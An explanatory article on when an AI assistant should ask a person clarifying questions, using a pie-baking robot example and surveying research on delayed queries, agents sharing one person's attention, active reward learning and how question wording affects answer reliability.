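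A note helps only if the person reads it and notices the mistake. Suppose reading it adds a loss of 0.2, and Alice catches a fraction x of the misunderstandings it could reveal. Deferring with a note then has a total loss of 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.3 × (1 − x). Asking now has a loss of 1, and so does deferring without a note once the possible misunderstanding is included. The note is better than both only if Alice catches more than two thirds of the misunderstandings. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment caught only 39% of the planted defects, though a wrong assumption in a one-line note should be easier to spot than a subtle error in code. If Alice is likely to leave the note unread, the robot should ask her before it starts.

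## What changes when answers are slow or one person serves several agents?

So far, Alice has answered the robot as soon as it asked. But someone who gets a message may take an hour to reply, and the assistant can work in the meantime. A question is pending from when the assistant sends it until the person answers. The assistant therefore has to decide both when to send a question and when it needs the answer.

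Suppose Alice is out and the robot can reach her only by text. Noticing the text subtracts 0.5 and answering it subtracts another 0.5, so a question still has a total penalty of 1. She has an even chance of replying in each step. If the robot texts her before making the crust, it makes the crust during the first step of waiting and then waits one more step on average, so it earns 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. If it makes the crust first and then texts her, it waits two steps on average and earns 7. The crust is a reward-robust action, so the robot can make it without an answer, but it should still text Alice first.

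### When no reply comes

Now suppose there is also a 0.2 chance that Alice's phone is off all evening. If the robot has texted her, made the crust and heard nothing, the chance that her phone is off has risen to 1/3, and so the chance of a reply in the next step is also 1/3. Waiting one more step is worth

−1 + (1/3) × 9.5 + (2/3) × 6 ≈ 6.17,

slightly more than the 6 it would earn by adding apple at once. After another silent step, the chance that her phone is off is 1/2 and waiting again is worth only 5.88, so the robot should stop waiting and add apple.

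*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) defines a transfer-of-control strategy as a planned sequence of steps in which an agent hands a decision to a person, takes it back, or changes other arrangements to gain time. Earlier systems chose once, either to ask a person and wait for an answer or to act alone. Waiting fails if the person never replies, and acting alone can lead to a poor decision that the person would have avoided.

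Scerri and his colleagues developed the idea for Electric Elves, a system that helped a research group at the University of Southern California with everyday tasks. Each researcher had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings and order meals. If Friday couldn't tell whether its user would get to a meeting on time, it could ask. If the user didn't reply, it could tell the other agents that the meeting would start late, which inconvenienced the other people but gave the user longer to answer. The single-choice approach failed badly when the group tried it. The later version ran for over six months and made many thousands of these decisions, often handing over control several times when a user didn't respond. Some users wanted to always make certain decisions themselves, so the researchers added rules that the agent's calculations could not override.

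### Choosing the question and the work together

Slow answers also affect which questions are worth asking. If the robot is about to roll out the crust, Alice's reply to a text about its thickness will probably come too late, but a question about the filling can still help.

*Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, a 2012 workshop paper by Cohn, Durfee and Singh, gives a method for choosing a question together with the work to do while waiting for the answer. The value of each pair is the reward the assistant collects while it waits, plus the expected value of its best plan from wherever the task stands when the answer arrives, minus a penalty for asking. The method finds the best interim work for each possible question and then picks the pair with the highest value.

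In their experiment, an agent built a machine from three components, each of which could be one of three types. Each component took two steps, and the agent couldn't change it afterwards. Every step before the machine was finished subtracted 0.2. At the start, the agent could ask which type the user would choose for one component. Asking this one question carried no penalty, and the answer came two steps later.

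Over 180 trials, the joint method did best. It tended to ask about a component it was unsure of and, while waiting, work on those it was surer of. An agent that kept its original order of work and chose the most useful question for that order did less well, because the answer to a better question would sometimes have arrived too late to use. An agent that did nothing until the answer arrived did worst, even worse than one that never asked. Asking carried no penalty, so the whole loss came from two idle steps.

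Cohn and colleagues assumed truthful answers and allowed only one pending question at a time. They did not study several agents competing for one person's attention, which they left to future work.

### Searching, working or asking

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) covers that case and adds that an agent can often look for an answer in existing records, such as past orders, old emails or a project's tests. In the pie task, the robot could search Alice's messages for a mention of a filling.

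Each task in their model lacks one piece of information and may also include some independent work, which doesn't depend on that information. In each period, an agent can make one search or do one unit of independent work, but not both. It can also send a question, which stays pending while the agent works or searches. The person is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. If a search succeeds first, the agent withdraws its question. There are four costs:

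- w, the cost of delay, for every period in which the task is unfinished
- c, the cost of a search
- κ, the cost of notifying the person that there is a question
- η, the cost of the person's time in answering it

A withdrawn question still costs κ, because the notification has already interrupted the person, but it doesn't cost η.

The agent doesn't know whether the records hold the answer. They do with probability p, and if so, each search finds it with probability α. By Bayes' rule, after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

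q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ].

This never rises with k, since each failure makes it more likely that the records don't hold the answer.

An agent that has finished all its independent work is blocked: it can only search, ask or wait. Wang and colleagues prove that a blocked agent needs just two thresholds on the number of failed searches. The first tells it when to ask. The second tells it when to stop searching while its question is pending. If the person is unavailable, another search is worthwhile as long as

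q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

The expression in brackets is what a successful search saves, which is the cost of the answer plus an average wait of 1/a periods.

For example, let w and η be 1, a = 0.5, c = 0.1, p = 0.6 and α = 0.5. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After four failures, the next search has a 4.3% chance and is still worth doing, but after five the chance falls to 2.2%, which is too low. A blocked agent with a pending question therefore stops after five failed searches, whatever the notification cost κ, but κ does affect when it asks. If κ is 1.5, the agent asks at once and searches while it waits. It asks after one failure if κ is 3, after three if κ is 8 and after six if κ is 60. When κ is 60, it searches longer before asking than it would with a question pending, because a success before it asks also avoids the notification.

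### Why useful work can bring a question forward

Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can give an agent reason to ask sooner. They compare two tasks that are identical except that one has a unit of independent work left. Delay, notification and an answer each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. One search settles whether the records hold the answer (α = 1). The table gives the expected total cost when p is 0.5.

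| Task | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the person is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

In the task with no other work, searching first adds 1.1 to the total for the search and the period it takes. Half the time the search fails, and the agent then needs a notification (1), an average wait of two periods (2) and an answer (1). The total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.10. Asking first adds 2 for the notification and the first period. Half the time the person answers at once, which adds 1. Otherwise the agent searches, which adds 0.1, and half of those searches fail, which adds 3 for the wait and the answer. The total is 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.5 × 3) = 3.30, which is higher, so the agent should search first.

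With one unit of work left, searching first takes at least two periods even if the search succeeds, because the agent can't work while it searches. If it asks first and the person is available, it can work while the person answers and finish in one period. Asking first is now slightly better, at 3.55 compared with 3.60 for searching first.

The best first move switches in this way when p is between 0.42 and 0.525. Both agents should ask first when p is below 0.42 and search first when it is above 0.525. Within the range, the unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer, from 0.5 to 0.75 when p is 0.5.

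In the original pie task, the robot did better to make the crust before asking, because a question was less of a burden later and Alice answered at once. Here a notification is the same burden whenever the agent sends it, and the answer may be slow, so the agent can gain by asking first and working while it waits.

The saving is only 0.05, and the agent gets it by asking the person more questions to finish the task sooner. If notifying the person carried a penalty of 3 instead of 1, the range would move down to between about 0.23 and 0.26, and at p = 0.5 both agents would search first. Whether the agent should ask early therefore depends on how a designer weighs an interruption against a delay.

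### Withdrawing a question

In some systems, an agent that asks a question hands the problem over and can't keep looking for the answer itself. With the same numbers and one unit of work, asking first would then cost 4.00, so searching first would be better, at 3.60. If the agent can search while the question is pending and withdraw the question if the search succeeds, the cost of asking first falls to 3.55, making it the best choice.

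When the agent can withdraw a question, the person may see more questions instead of fewer. An early question is less of a commitment, so the agent asks in cases where it would otherwise have searched first. The person sees a question every time instead of half the time, and answers with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5. On average, the task finishes 0.75 periods sooner and the agent saves 0.05 on searches, but it spends 0.50 more on notifications and 0.25 more on answers.

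Wang and colleagues also tested settings with repeated searches and more work. Withdrawal lowered the best achievable cost in every setting and raised the number of answers in 19–40% of them. An extra unit of work raised the number of answers in at least 88% of settings. They conclude that designers shouldn't judge an agent only by how rarely it asks.

### One person, many agents

One person may run many agents at once. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied the staff of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. By August 2026, interactive AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck for what the agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

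Waiting for human input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune report on the study. This figure doesn't measure how much is lost, because an agent may be waiting for its next instruction or a review of its work rather than an answer, and an idle agent matters only if its task is urgent. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Wang and colleagues' model likewise attaches the penalty for delay to the unfinished task.

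Hochstein also quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares the agents to children who sound as alarmed about needing a juice box opened as about a bleeding finger. Some staff have set up an agent to triage other agents' requests.

Wang and colleagues prove that a triage system cannot always put the right question first if it scores each question only on its own task. This holds even if the score counts both the task's urgency and the chance that the agent will find the answer itself. Their example has three blocked agents and a person who is always available but answers one question per period. It assumes almost no penalty for searches, notifications or answers.

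| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |

With only A and B, the person should answer A first while B searches, because the total cost is 6.100, compared with 6.135 for answering B first. Once C joins, answering B first is better, with a total cost of 7.360 compared with 7.650 for answering A first. A and B themselves have not changed, so any score that rates each one separately and put A first before will still put A first, which is now the wrong order.

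The reason is that C can't finish until the person has time for it. If the person answers A first, B's search will probably fail and B will need an answer too. If the person answers B first, A will probably find its own answer. Answering A first therefore adds an average of 0.65 answers before C's turn, so C loses 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325. That outweighs the 0.035 advantage of answering A first.

### Putting a price on shared attention

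An exact solution would consider every agent's situation at once, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP) approximates it using problems small enough to solve exactly:

1. Find the lowest expected cost of each task if it had a person to itself.
2. Find the lowest expected cost of each pair of tasks if they shared one person.
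3. Subtract the two separate costs from the cost of the pair. The difference is the price of sharing the person's attention.
4. Estimate the future cost of the whole set by adding up the separate costs and all the pairwise prices.
5. In each period, choose the combination of questions, searches and work with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. Then observe what happens and repeat.

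When two blocked tasks can't find their own answers, sharing one person adds an expected loss equal to the smaller of their per-period delay losses divided by a, the chance that the person is available in a given period. Suppose the delay losses are 4 and 1 per period and the person is available half the time. The person answers the more urgent question first, so the other task waits two extra periods on average, which adds a loss of 2.

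PCP is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. When no search can succeed, its cost is at most twice the lowest possible. No such general guarantee exists when searches can still succeed, so the evidence for that case comes from experiments. Wang and colleagues compared PCP with other policies on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, small enough to calculate the lowest possible cost.

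| Policy | Mean cost above the optimum | Largest | Mean saving from using PCP instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Same method without pairwise prices | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Work until blocked, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

PCP costs 18–31% less on average than the three simple rules. Most of that saving comes from planning each task well, since the version without pairwise prices is only about 1% worse. The prices matter more when many agents share a person. In simulations, they saved an average of 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. Without them, each agent ignores the delay its question causes the others, so the agents ask too much and search too little.

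The simple rules also do worse in some settings than in others. Always asking about the most urgent task was only 6.3% worse than the optimum when the person was always available, but 60.1% worse when the person was available a quarter of the time.

Sharing a person also changes how late an agent can safely ask a question. Suppose five agents each have five periods of work left, and a person who is always available can answer one question per period. Any one agent could safely wait until its last period to ask. If all five wait that long, four finish late, by one, two, three and four periods. If they start sending questions in the first period, they all finish on time. PCP can miss this problem because any two of the agents could wait without trouble, so the price for each pair is zero. When two plans look equally good, it therefore chooses the one in which the person answers a question now.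 When it instead broke ties in favour of not sending questions, its largest gap on the synthetic tasks rose from 1.87% to 15.2%.

### A test with language-model agents

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchasing tasks. From four suppliers, each agent had to choose the cheapest that could deliver by a deadline it didn't know. In the meantime, it could extract prices from a messy list and calculate total costs. Each search returned six documents. The real requirement was among them only if the search had succeeded, and the rest were decoys such as old drafts and the requirements for other purchases. A script played the person.

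The agents recognized all 91 successful searches, rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the requirement, and chose the right supplier in all 640 tasks. Any difference in cost therefore came from how the policies timed searches and questions.

When the person was always available and a search cost 1.5, PCP, PCP without pairwise prices, and always asking had the same cost, because all three asked every question and never searched. When the person was available only a quarter of the time, PCP's mean cost was 40.3, compared with 46.6 for the other two. A search had a 24% chance of success, which was too low to justify the cost of 1.5 for the agent making it. PCP still made 3.6 searches per set of four tasks, because a successful search also freed the person for the other agents.

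PCP's mean saving in that setting was 11.2%, but the standard deviation was 27.2% over only ten sets of tasks. The saving depended a lot on when the person happened to be free. The model predicts a saving of 9.4%, which makes the result more credible than the ten sets alone would.

### What the model takes for granted

The policy requires values for a, p and α, which a real system would have to estimate. Wang and colleagues tested PCP with wrong values on 144 sets of four tasks. Its mean gap from the optimum rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but the largest gap was 10.3%. When they set the person's availability 0.2 too low, the version without pairwise prices did better than PCP. The policy also requires the urgency of each task, which the agents in the engineer's complaint conveyed badly.

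In the model, every answer and every successful search is correct. A real record may be out of date, so an agent that withdraws its question after finding one could finish the task wrongly and never learn of the mistake. Asking would then be worth more than it is in the model.

The agents in this model also never act on a guess. Alice's robot can stop waiting and add apple, but these agents must keep a task open until they have the missing information. Agents whose work is easy to redo therefore need the person less than they do in the model.

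It also assumes that the person's availability in one period is independent of their availability in the next, and that each notification burdens them equally. In practice, people often check in for a while and answer several questions together. Wang and colleagues suggest agents should have their questions ready when such a session starts. Questions that share one interruption, like the two for Alice earlier, would also be less of a burden than the model assumes.

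## How does this compare with asking everything before starting?

A designer can avoid most of these timing problems by having the assistant ask all its questions before it starts work. When the assistant also chooses the questions, researchers call this active reward learning. The two-phase version works as follows:

1. The assistant starts with a belief over the candidate rewards, such as 0.6 for apple and 0.4 for cherry.
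2. It scores the questions it could ask, often by information gain, and asks the best one. It might request a rating, a choice between two options or a demonstration.
3. It updates its belief with Bayes' rule.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a fixed number of questions or a chosen level of confidence.
5. It fixes its estimate of the reward, for example by averaging the remaining candidates, weighted by their probabilities.
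6. It finds the best policy for this estimate and follows it without asking anything else.

In the pie task, a two-phase robot can call Alice at work and earn 7, or do nothing until she is home and earn 8. It can't earn 9, because that requires making the crust before asking.

### Asking only what could change the plan

An assistant that asks first can waste questions on details that don't affect its plan. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called IDRL that reduces this waste. In the opening example, a robot has four moves to collect food for a person from a map with a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. More food is always better, but the robot doesn't know how much the person likes each one. It can ask for ratings. Only two routes could be the best, and both collect the cherry and skip the pear,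 so the robot asks only about the apple and the corn. A method that tried to learn the whole reward would ask about all four foods.

IDRL finds such questions in five steps:

1. Draw several possible rewards at random from the current belief and find a good policy for each. These policies form a shortlist.
2. Pick the two policies on the shortlist whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
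3. Ask the question that should reveal the most about that difference.
4. Update the belief, refresh the shortlist if there is time, and repeat.
5. Stop after a set number of questions, or once the estimate settles, and train a final policy on the average estimated reward.

The difference between two policies is

G(π₁) − G(π₂) = Σ_s [f₁(s) − f₂(s)] · r(s),

where r(s) is the reward in state s, and f₁(s) and f₂(s) are the expected numbers of visits to s under each policy, discounted over time. A state that both policies visit equally often drops out of the sum, however uncertain its reward is.

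Suppose the robot's uncertainty about each food's reward is independent, with a variance of 9 for the cherry and the pear, 4 for the apple and 1 for the corn. The difference in reward between the two routes is the apple's reward minus the corn's, so its variance is 4 + 1 = 5. An exact rating for the apple cuts that variance to 1, while a rating for the cherry leaves it at 5. A robot using IDRL therefore asks about the apple, while one using a method that targets the largest uncertainty asks about the cherry or the pear.

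Lindner and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated 20 short clips of movement. The table gives the regret of the final policy (lower is better).

| How the assistant chose its 20 questions | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 | 2–3 hours |
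| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 | 2–3 hours |
| IDRL, shortlist built once | 7.6 | 12 | about 20 and 10 hours |
| IDRL, shortlist updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 | about 40 hours |

The other methods asked about clips from the whole corridor. IDRL asked first about movement near the start, where the robot was, and moved on as its policy improved. Choosing questions for information gain about the whole reward did no better here than choosing them at random. On a set of standard movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, IDRL learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few.

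IDRL sometimes produced a much better policy without estimating the reward more accurately overall. Lindner and colleagues warn that it may not be the best method for learning a reward that carries over to other environments. An assistant that asks only what it needs to know for one task learns less that is useful for later tasks.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a later method, which chooses questions based on demonstrations a person has already given. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might take care to avoid a laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup comes to people. The robot works out from the demonstrations which features the person taught well and which poorly, and a language model helps it identify irrelevant ones. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards its estimate of how much distance from people matters, and assumes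 that an apple on the table doesn't matter. It then shows the person two movements that differ in their distance from people and says which feature to look at.

In simulation, Merker and colleagues' starting belief did up to 30.8% better than the standard one when the robot could ask only a few questions. The standard approach treats the poor demonstrations as reliable, so the robot has to use its early questions to correct for them. In a user study, the new starting belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it more than either alone.

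Choosing questions by information gain can also lose its advantage as the number of unknowns grows. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), it needed fewer questions than random questioning on small problems but more on the largest.

### When to stop asking

A two-phase assistant also has to decide when to stop asking. The simplest rule is a fixed number of questions. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) allow 60 comparisons, then train a policy on the learned reward for a million steps without asking more. Their reward model is a neural network, and they make choosing each question much faster by tracking uncertainty along only 200 directions in which the network's parameters can vary. On 12 simulated tasks, the final policies did as well as policies trained on the true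 reward, or slightly worse. Most of the answers were synthetic. When the answers came from a crowd of human annotators, who disagreed with one another, none of the methods Zhou and Biyik tried predicted them well.

A budget can be too large for an easy task and too small for a hard one. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) instead aim for a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Their assistant asks an expert to demonstrate what to do in chosen situations. If one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the alternative is worth 1, the assistant already knows which to take and doesn't need to ask whether the value is 5 or 7, though an assistant trying to learn the reward itself might still ask.

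Bajgar and colleagues' method reached its target, with ε and δ both set to 0.1, by the 50th demonstration on a grid of 100 squares with two possible starting points. They also proved an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations, but it is very loose. For a grid of this size with four possible moves and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is more than a trillion. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extended related ways of choosing demonstrations beyond small grids to Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, where these methods did much better than requesting demonstrations at random.

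Bajgar and colleagues' target doesn't include the burden of asking, so a designer has to account for it when choosing ε and δ. If these are too strict, the assistant will keep asking after the answers are no longer worth the interruption.

Language models often make the opposite mistake and ask too little before starting. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models vague requests, such as "I need something to keep him busy" from someone who wanted a particular toy excavator. The model could question a simulated user until it chose to end the conversation and start the task. The experimenters then checked which of 15 similar tasks the model thought most likely. On average, the model was right 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for coding. Guessing at random would give 7%, and people in the same role reached 48%.

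GPT-5.4 started after about two turns on average, whatever the type of task. Stopping early is especially harmful in a two-phase design, because the assistant can't ask questions later. But asking for longer was not enough. The smallest Qwen3.5 model took six to eight turns and still found the right task only 16–25% of the time. The models were from early 2026 and ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so these figures may understate what newer models can do.

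### What a two-phase assistant cannot do

Better questions don't remove the limits of separating learning from acting. Shah and colleagues' 2020 paper describes three kinds of behaviour that an assistant can show only if it combines the two. Shah gave an example of each on TalkRL.

When the robot makes the crust first, it is planning around an answer it doesn't have yet. A two-phase design can't do this because one part asks the questions and a separate part plans the baking, so the baking plan can't include a question.

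A combined assistant can also limit its questions to situations that are likely to arise. Shah imagined a new household robot trying to learn its owner's whole reward. It sensibly asks what time she likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, and then where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All three answers would tell it something about her reward. To see that the last question can wait, the robot has to predict what it will be doing, and that is part of planning. A combined assistant plans as it learns, so it would ask about hiding places only if it learned that aliens were likely to land.

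IDRL partly answers this criticism because it weights each state by how often the robot expects to visit it, so a Martian landing would have almost no effect on its choice of question. But it still has to ask about anything that is reasonably likely to matter, even if the robot will find out an hour later that it doesn't matter.

The last behaviour is learning from what a person does while the task is under way. In Shah's example, a kitchen robot starts by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is useful whatever the person is planning. When it sees the person collecting ingredients for a pie, it fetches a mixing bowl and an egg beater. A two-phase robot could learn from the same actions, but it would first have to watch someone bake from start to finish and could help only the next time, when the person might want something else.

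Shah also explained that two-phase reward learning is the special case of assistance in which all the communication comes first. A combined assistant can therefore follow any two-phase plan, and many others. If both plan perfectly with the same beliefs, the combined assistant can't do worse on average. Shah noted that the paper is about such ideal assistants, not how to build them. A real assistant that plans only approximately could do worse than a well-built two-phase one.

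People often suggested to Shah that an assistant could alternate between the two parts, such as ten steps of learning and then ten of acting. He said this doesn't work if the parts don't share their plans. In the earlier fruit crumble example, the planning part doesn't account for Alice answering a question later. It calculates an expected reward of 6 for a pie and 8 for a crumble, so it makes the crumble topping instead of a crust. When Alice gets home, the learning part can ask about the filling, but her answer is no longer useful. The robot earns 8, or 7 if it asks anyway. A robot that plans for her answer makes the crust and earns 9.

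All this concerns what an assistant does during a task, which is separate from how it is trained. As Shah pointed out, developers can use human feedback to train an assistant that behaves either way. Even a two-phase training process like Zhou and Biyik's could produce an assistant that stops halfway through a task to ask about the filling, if it was able to ask questions in training.

### Ten branches, one of which occurs

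The number of questions differs most when a task could go many ways. Suppose Alice asks the robot to cook whatever vegetable arrives in a delivery box. It is equally likely to be any of ten vegetables, and the robot is unsure how she would like each one cooked. The rewards and the 60% chance of guessing right are the same as for the pie, and a question's penalty of 1 again splits into 0.8 for the interruption and 0.2 for the answer. Alice is home throughout.

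| Plan | Questions | Expected value of the dish | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ask about all ten first, one at a time | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ask about all ten first, together | 10 | 10 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Open the box, then ask | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Asking everything first takes ten questions, while waiting takes one. IDRL wouldn't reduce the number of questions, because each vegetable is equally likely and each answer could change what the robot does. If each vegetable led to ten further situations, each with its own open detail, asking everything first would take 110 questions and waiting would take two.

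Before the box arrives, an answer about leeks is worth only 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, since there is a 90% chance that the robot won't need it. That is less than the penalty of 1, so a two-phase robot that judged each question separately would ask nothing and earn 6. If it asks several questions together, each one adds 0.4 in value and 0.2 in penalty, so with more than four questions the total value exceeds the total penalty, including the 0.8 for interrupting.

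But ten branches require ten questions only if Alice's answer about leeks reveals nothing about how she wants her carrots. If she wants all her vegetables roasted, she can say so once at the start, and the robot earns 9 without waiting for the box.

### What asking first does better

Small changes to this example favour asking first. A longer task may pass through several branches, and if three of the ten come up at separate times, waiting subtracts 3, slightly more than the 2.8 for asking about all ten together. Some people may also prefer a single interruption for its own sake. *PrefIx* (2026), a project on adapting agents to users' preferences, includes one simulated user who dislikes piecemeal questions and another who prefers them to come gradually. Both users are invented, so they don't show how common either preference is.

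Answers can also be useful in later tasks. Suppose a new box arrives every week and the robot remembers what Alice has told it. A robot that waits asks only about vegetables it hasn't seen before, so after n boxes it has asked 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) questions on average. Each question has a penalty of 1, so the average total is 2.7 after three boxes and 3.4 after four. Asking about all ten together has a penalty of 2.8, which is lower from the fourth box on, as long as Alice's tastes don't change. This benefit depends on asking broadly, which IDRL doesn't do.

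A robot that asks first doesn't depend on reaching Alice later. If she has probability r of being away when the box arrives, and the robot then has to guess, waiting earns 9 − 3r on average. This is less than the 7.2 from asking first when r is above 0.6. Waiting is therefore better even with a fairly high chance of not reaching her, but only because the robot guesses well. If its guesses were right only 10% of the time, waiting would earn 9 − 8r, and asking first would be better once r passed about 0.23.

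Asking first also gives Alice a complete plan to check. The robot can show her a list of ten vegetables with a cooking method for each, and she can correct it before the robot cooks anything. A robot that waits can only tell her that it will open the box and then ask. Developers benefit too, because they can test a fixed reward estimate before an assistant acts on it. Zhou and Biyik, for example, checked their learned rewards against comparisons they had kept out of training.

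Asking everything first is also simpler to engineer. Once the assistant has fixed its estimate of what the person wants, it has an ordinary planning problem with a known reward, and as Lindner and colleagues note, any reinforcement-learning algorithm can be used. An assistant that combines asking and acting has to keep updating its belief while it works, and it needs a model of how the person will respond later. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant shows that this can work on large problems, but it is still more complex than asking a list of questions. In its household test, REVOIR asked everything before cooking and still did better than methods that could ask along the way, which suggests that good questions can matter more than good timing.

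A designer can have the robot ask some questions at the start and leave others for later. While Alice is giving the robot its instructions, she has already stopped what she was doing, so another question subtracts only 0.2. A separate question later would subtract 1, but only if the robot needed the answer. By the deferral rule, the robot should ask straight away about any vegetable with more than a 20% chance of arriving and leave the others until it opens the box. With ten equally likely vegetables, it should leave them all until then. If leeks arrived in half the boxes, it should ask about leeks before Alice went back to work.

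## Do people answer concrete questions better than abstract ones?

Most of the calculations so far have taken Alice's answers as true. In practice she may misunderstand a question, answer in a hurry or not have made up her mind, and the way the robot asks affects how often this happens.

Suppose the robot gets the right filling from Alice's answer with probability r, whichever filling she wants. A robot that follows her answers earns 10r on average, and one that adds apple without asking earns 6, so the question is worth 10r − 6. This formula applies when r is at least 0.6. Below that, Alice would still be more likely to want apple even after she answered "cherry", so her answer couldn't change the pie and the question would be worth nothing.

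The robot might ask Alice what sort of pie she feels like and hear "something fruity, not too sharp". If it interprets such replies correctly 70% of the time, the question is worth 1, which only offsets the penalty of 1 for asking. If the robot instead holds up a bag of apples and a bowl of cherries and asks which should go into tonight's pie, it might interpret her answer correctly 90% of the time. That question is worth 3, for a net gain of 2. (Both percentages are invented.) Every ten percentage points of reliability add 1 to the question's value, which equals the penalty for interrupting Alice at home.

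Asking the vague question twice doesn't solve the problem. Even if her two answers were independent, together they would be worth only 1.42, while asking twice subtracts 2. The answers probably wouldn't be independent, since a question that confused her once is likely to confuse her again.

### Mistakes are likelier when the options are close

Researchers usually assume that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. In the standard noisy-choice model, the probability that a person picks option A over option B is

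P(A) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))],

where R is the person's reward for each option and β measures how reliably they pick the better one. At β = 0 they choose at random. At β = 1 they pick the better option 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2 and 95% if it is higher by 3.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, give the example of a self-driving car that has to learn how fast a person likes to merge into traffic. Every speed from 20 to 30 miles per hour is equally likely. The car could halve this range by asking whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

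Suppose the person's reward falls by 1 for every mile per hour away from their preferred speed, and β is 1. Someone who prefers 22 mph would pick 24.9 over 25.1 only 55% of the time. The car could instead offer a choice between 22 and 28, which is just as concrete and splits the range at the same point. That question is easier to answer, and the same person would pick 22 more than 99% of the time.

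The model doesn't account for how a question is worded. With β = 1 and a difference of 10 between the fillings, Alice would name the wrong one about once in 22,000 answers, however badly the robot worded the question. Answers that are right 70% of the time correspond to a β of about 0.085, and answers that are right 90% of the time to about 0.22. A designer who uses the model therefore has to estimate β separately for each way of asking.

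### Choosing questions that people can answer

Information gain ignores how much each mistake matters, but it does penalize questions that a person can't answer reliably. Bıyık and colleagues write it as

H(answer) − E_θ[H(answer | θ)].

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's reward, and it comes entirely from the person's inconsistency. The first term is 1 bit for both questions about merging. Under the assumptions above, subtracting the second term leaves about 0.007 bits for the choice between 24.9 and 25.1, and about 0.76 bits for the choice between 22 and 28.

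An older method, called volume removal, favors questions whose answers seem equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing a person the same movement twice would get the highest possible score under this method, although the answer would reveal nothing. The same question scores zero under information gain.

They compared the two methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. In each task, a participant saw 30 pairs of movements, half chosen by each method and mixed in random order, and picked the better movement in each pair. People rated the pairs chosen by information gain as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also found fewer of those pairs impossible to tell apart and preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them.

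Bıyık and colleagues measured accuracy, as distinct from ease, only for simulated users, whose true preferences they had set. These users made fewer mistakes when questions were chosen for information gain, especially early on. Letting them answer "about equal" reduced mistakes further.

A concrete question can still be hard to understand. In a separate study, 15 people trained a robot arm either by steering it through the task five times or by steering it once and then comparing 15 pairs of movements chosen by volume removal. They preferred the robot trained with comparisons, but didn't find the training significantly easier. One participant said it was tricky to work out what they were being asked in the comparisons.

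### Rules and examples

A robot can ask about a general rule or about one example. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, first studied what people ask when they are the learners. Twelve people watched videos of four simple tasks, such as stacking coloured circles to represent a sandwich, and could ask as many questions as they liked. Each asked roughly 41 questions. Of these, 82% were about a general feature of the task, such as whether other colours were allowed, 14% asked whether a particular action was correct, and 4% asked for a demonstration.

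But with 59% of their questions about features, people also pointed, held up an object or acted out what they meant. One participant tried several grips on a block while asking whether the grip mattered. These examples made the question clear to the listener, even though it was about a rule.

In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink, and the robot asked two scripted questions about each task.

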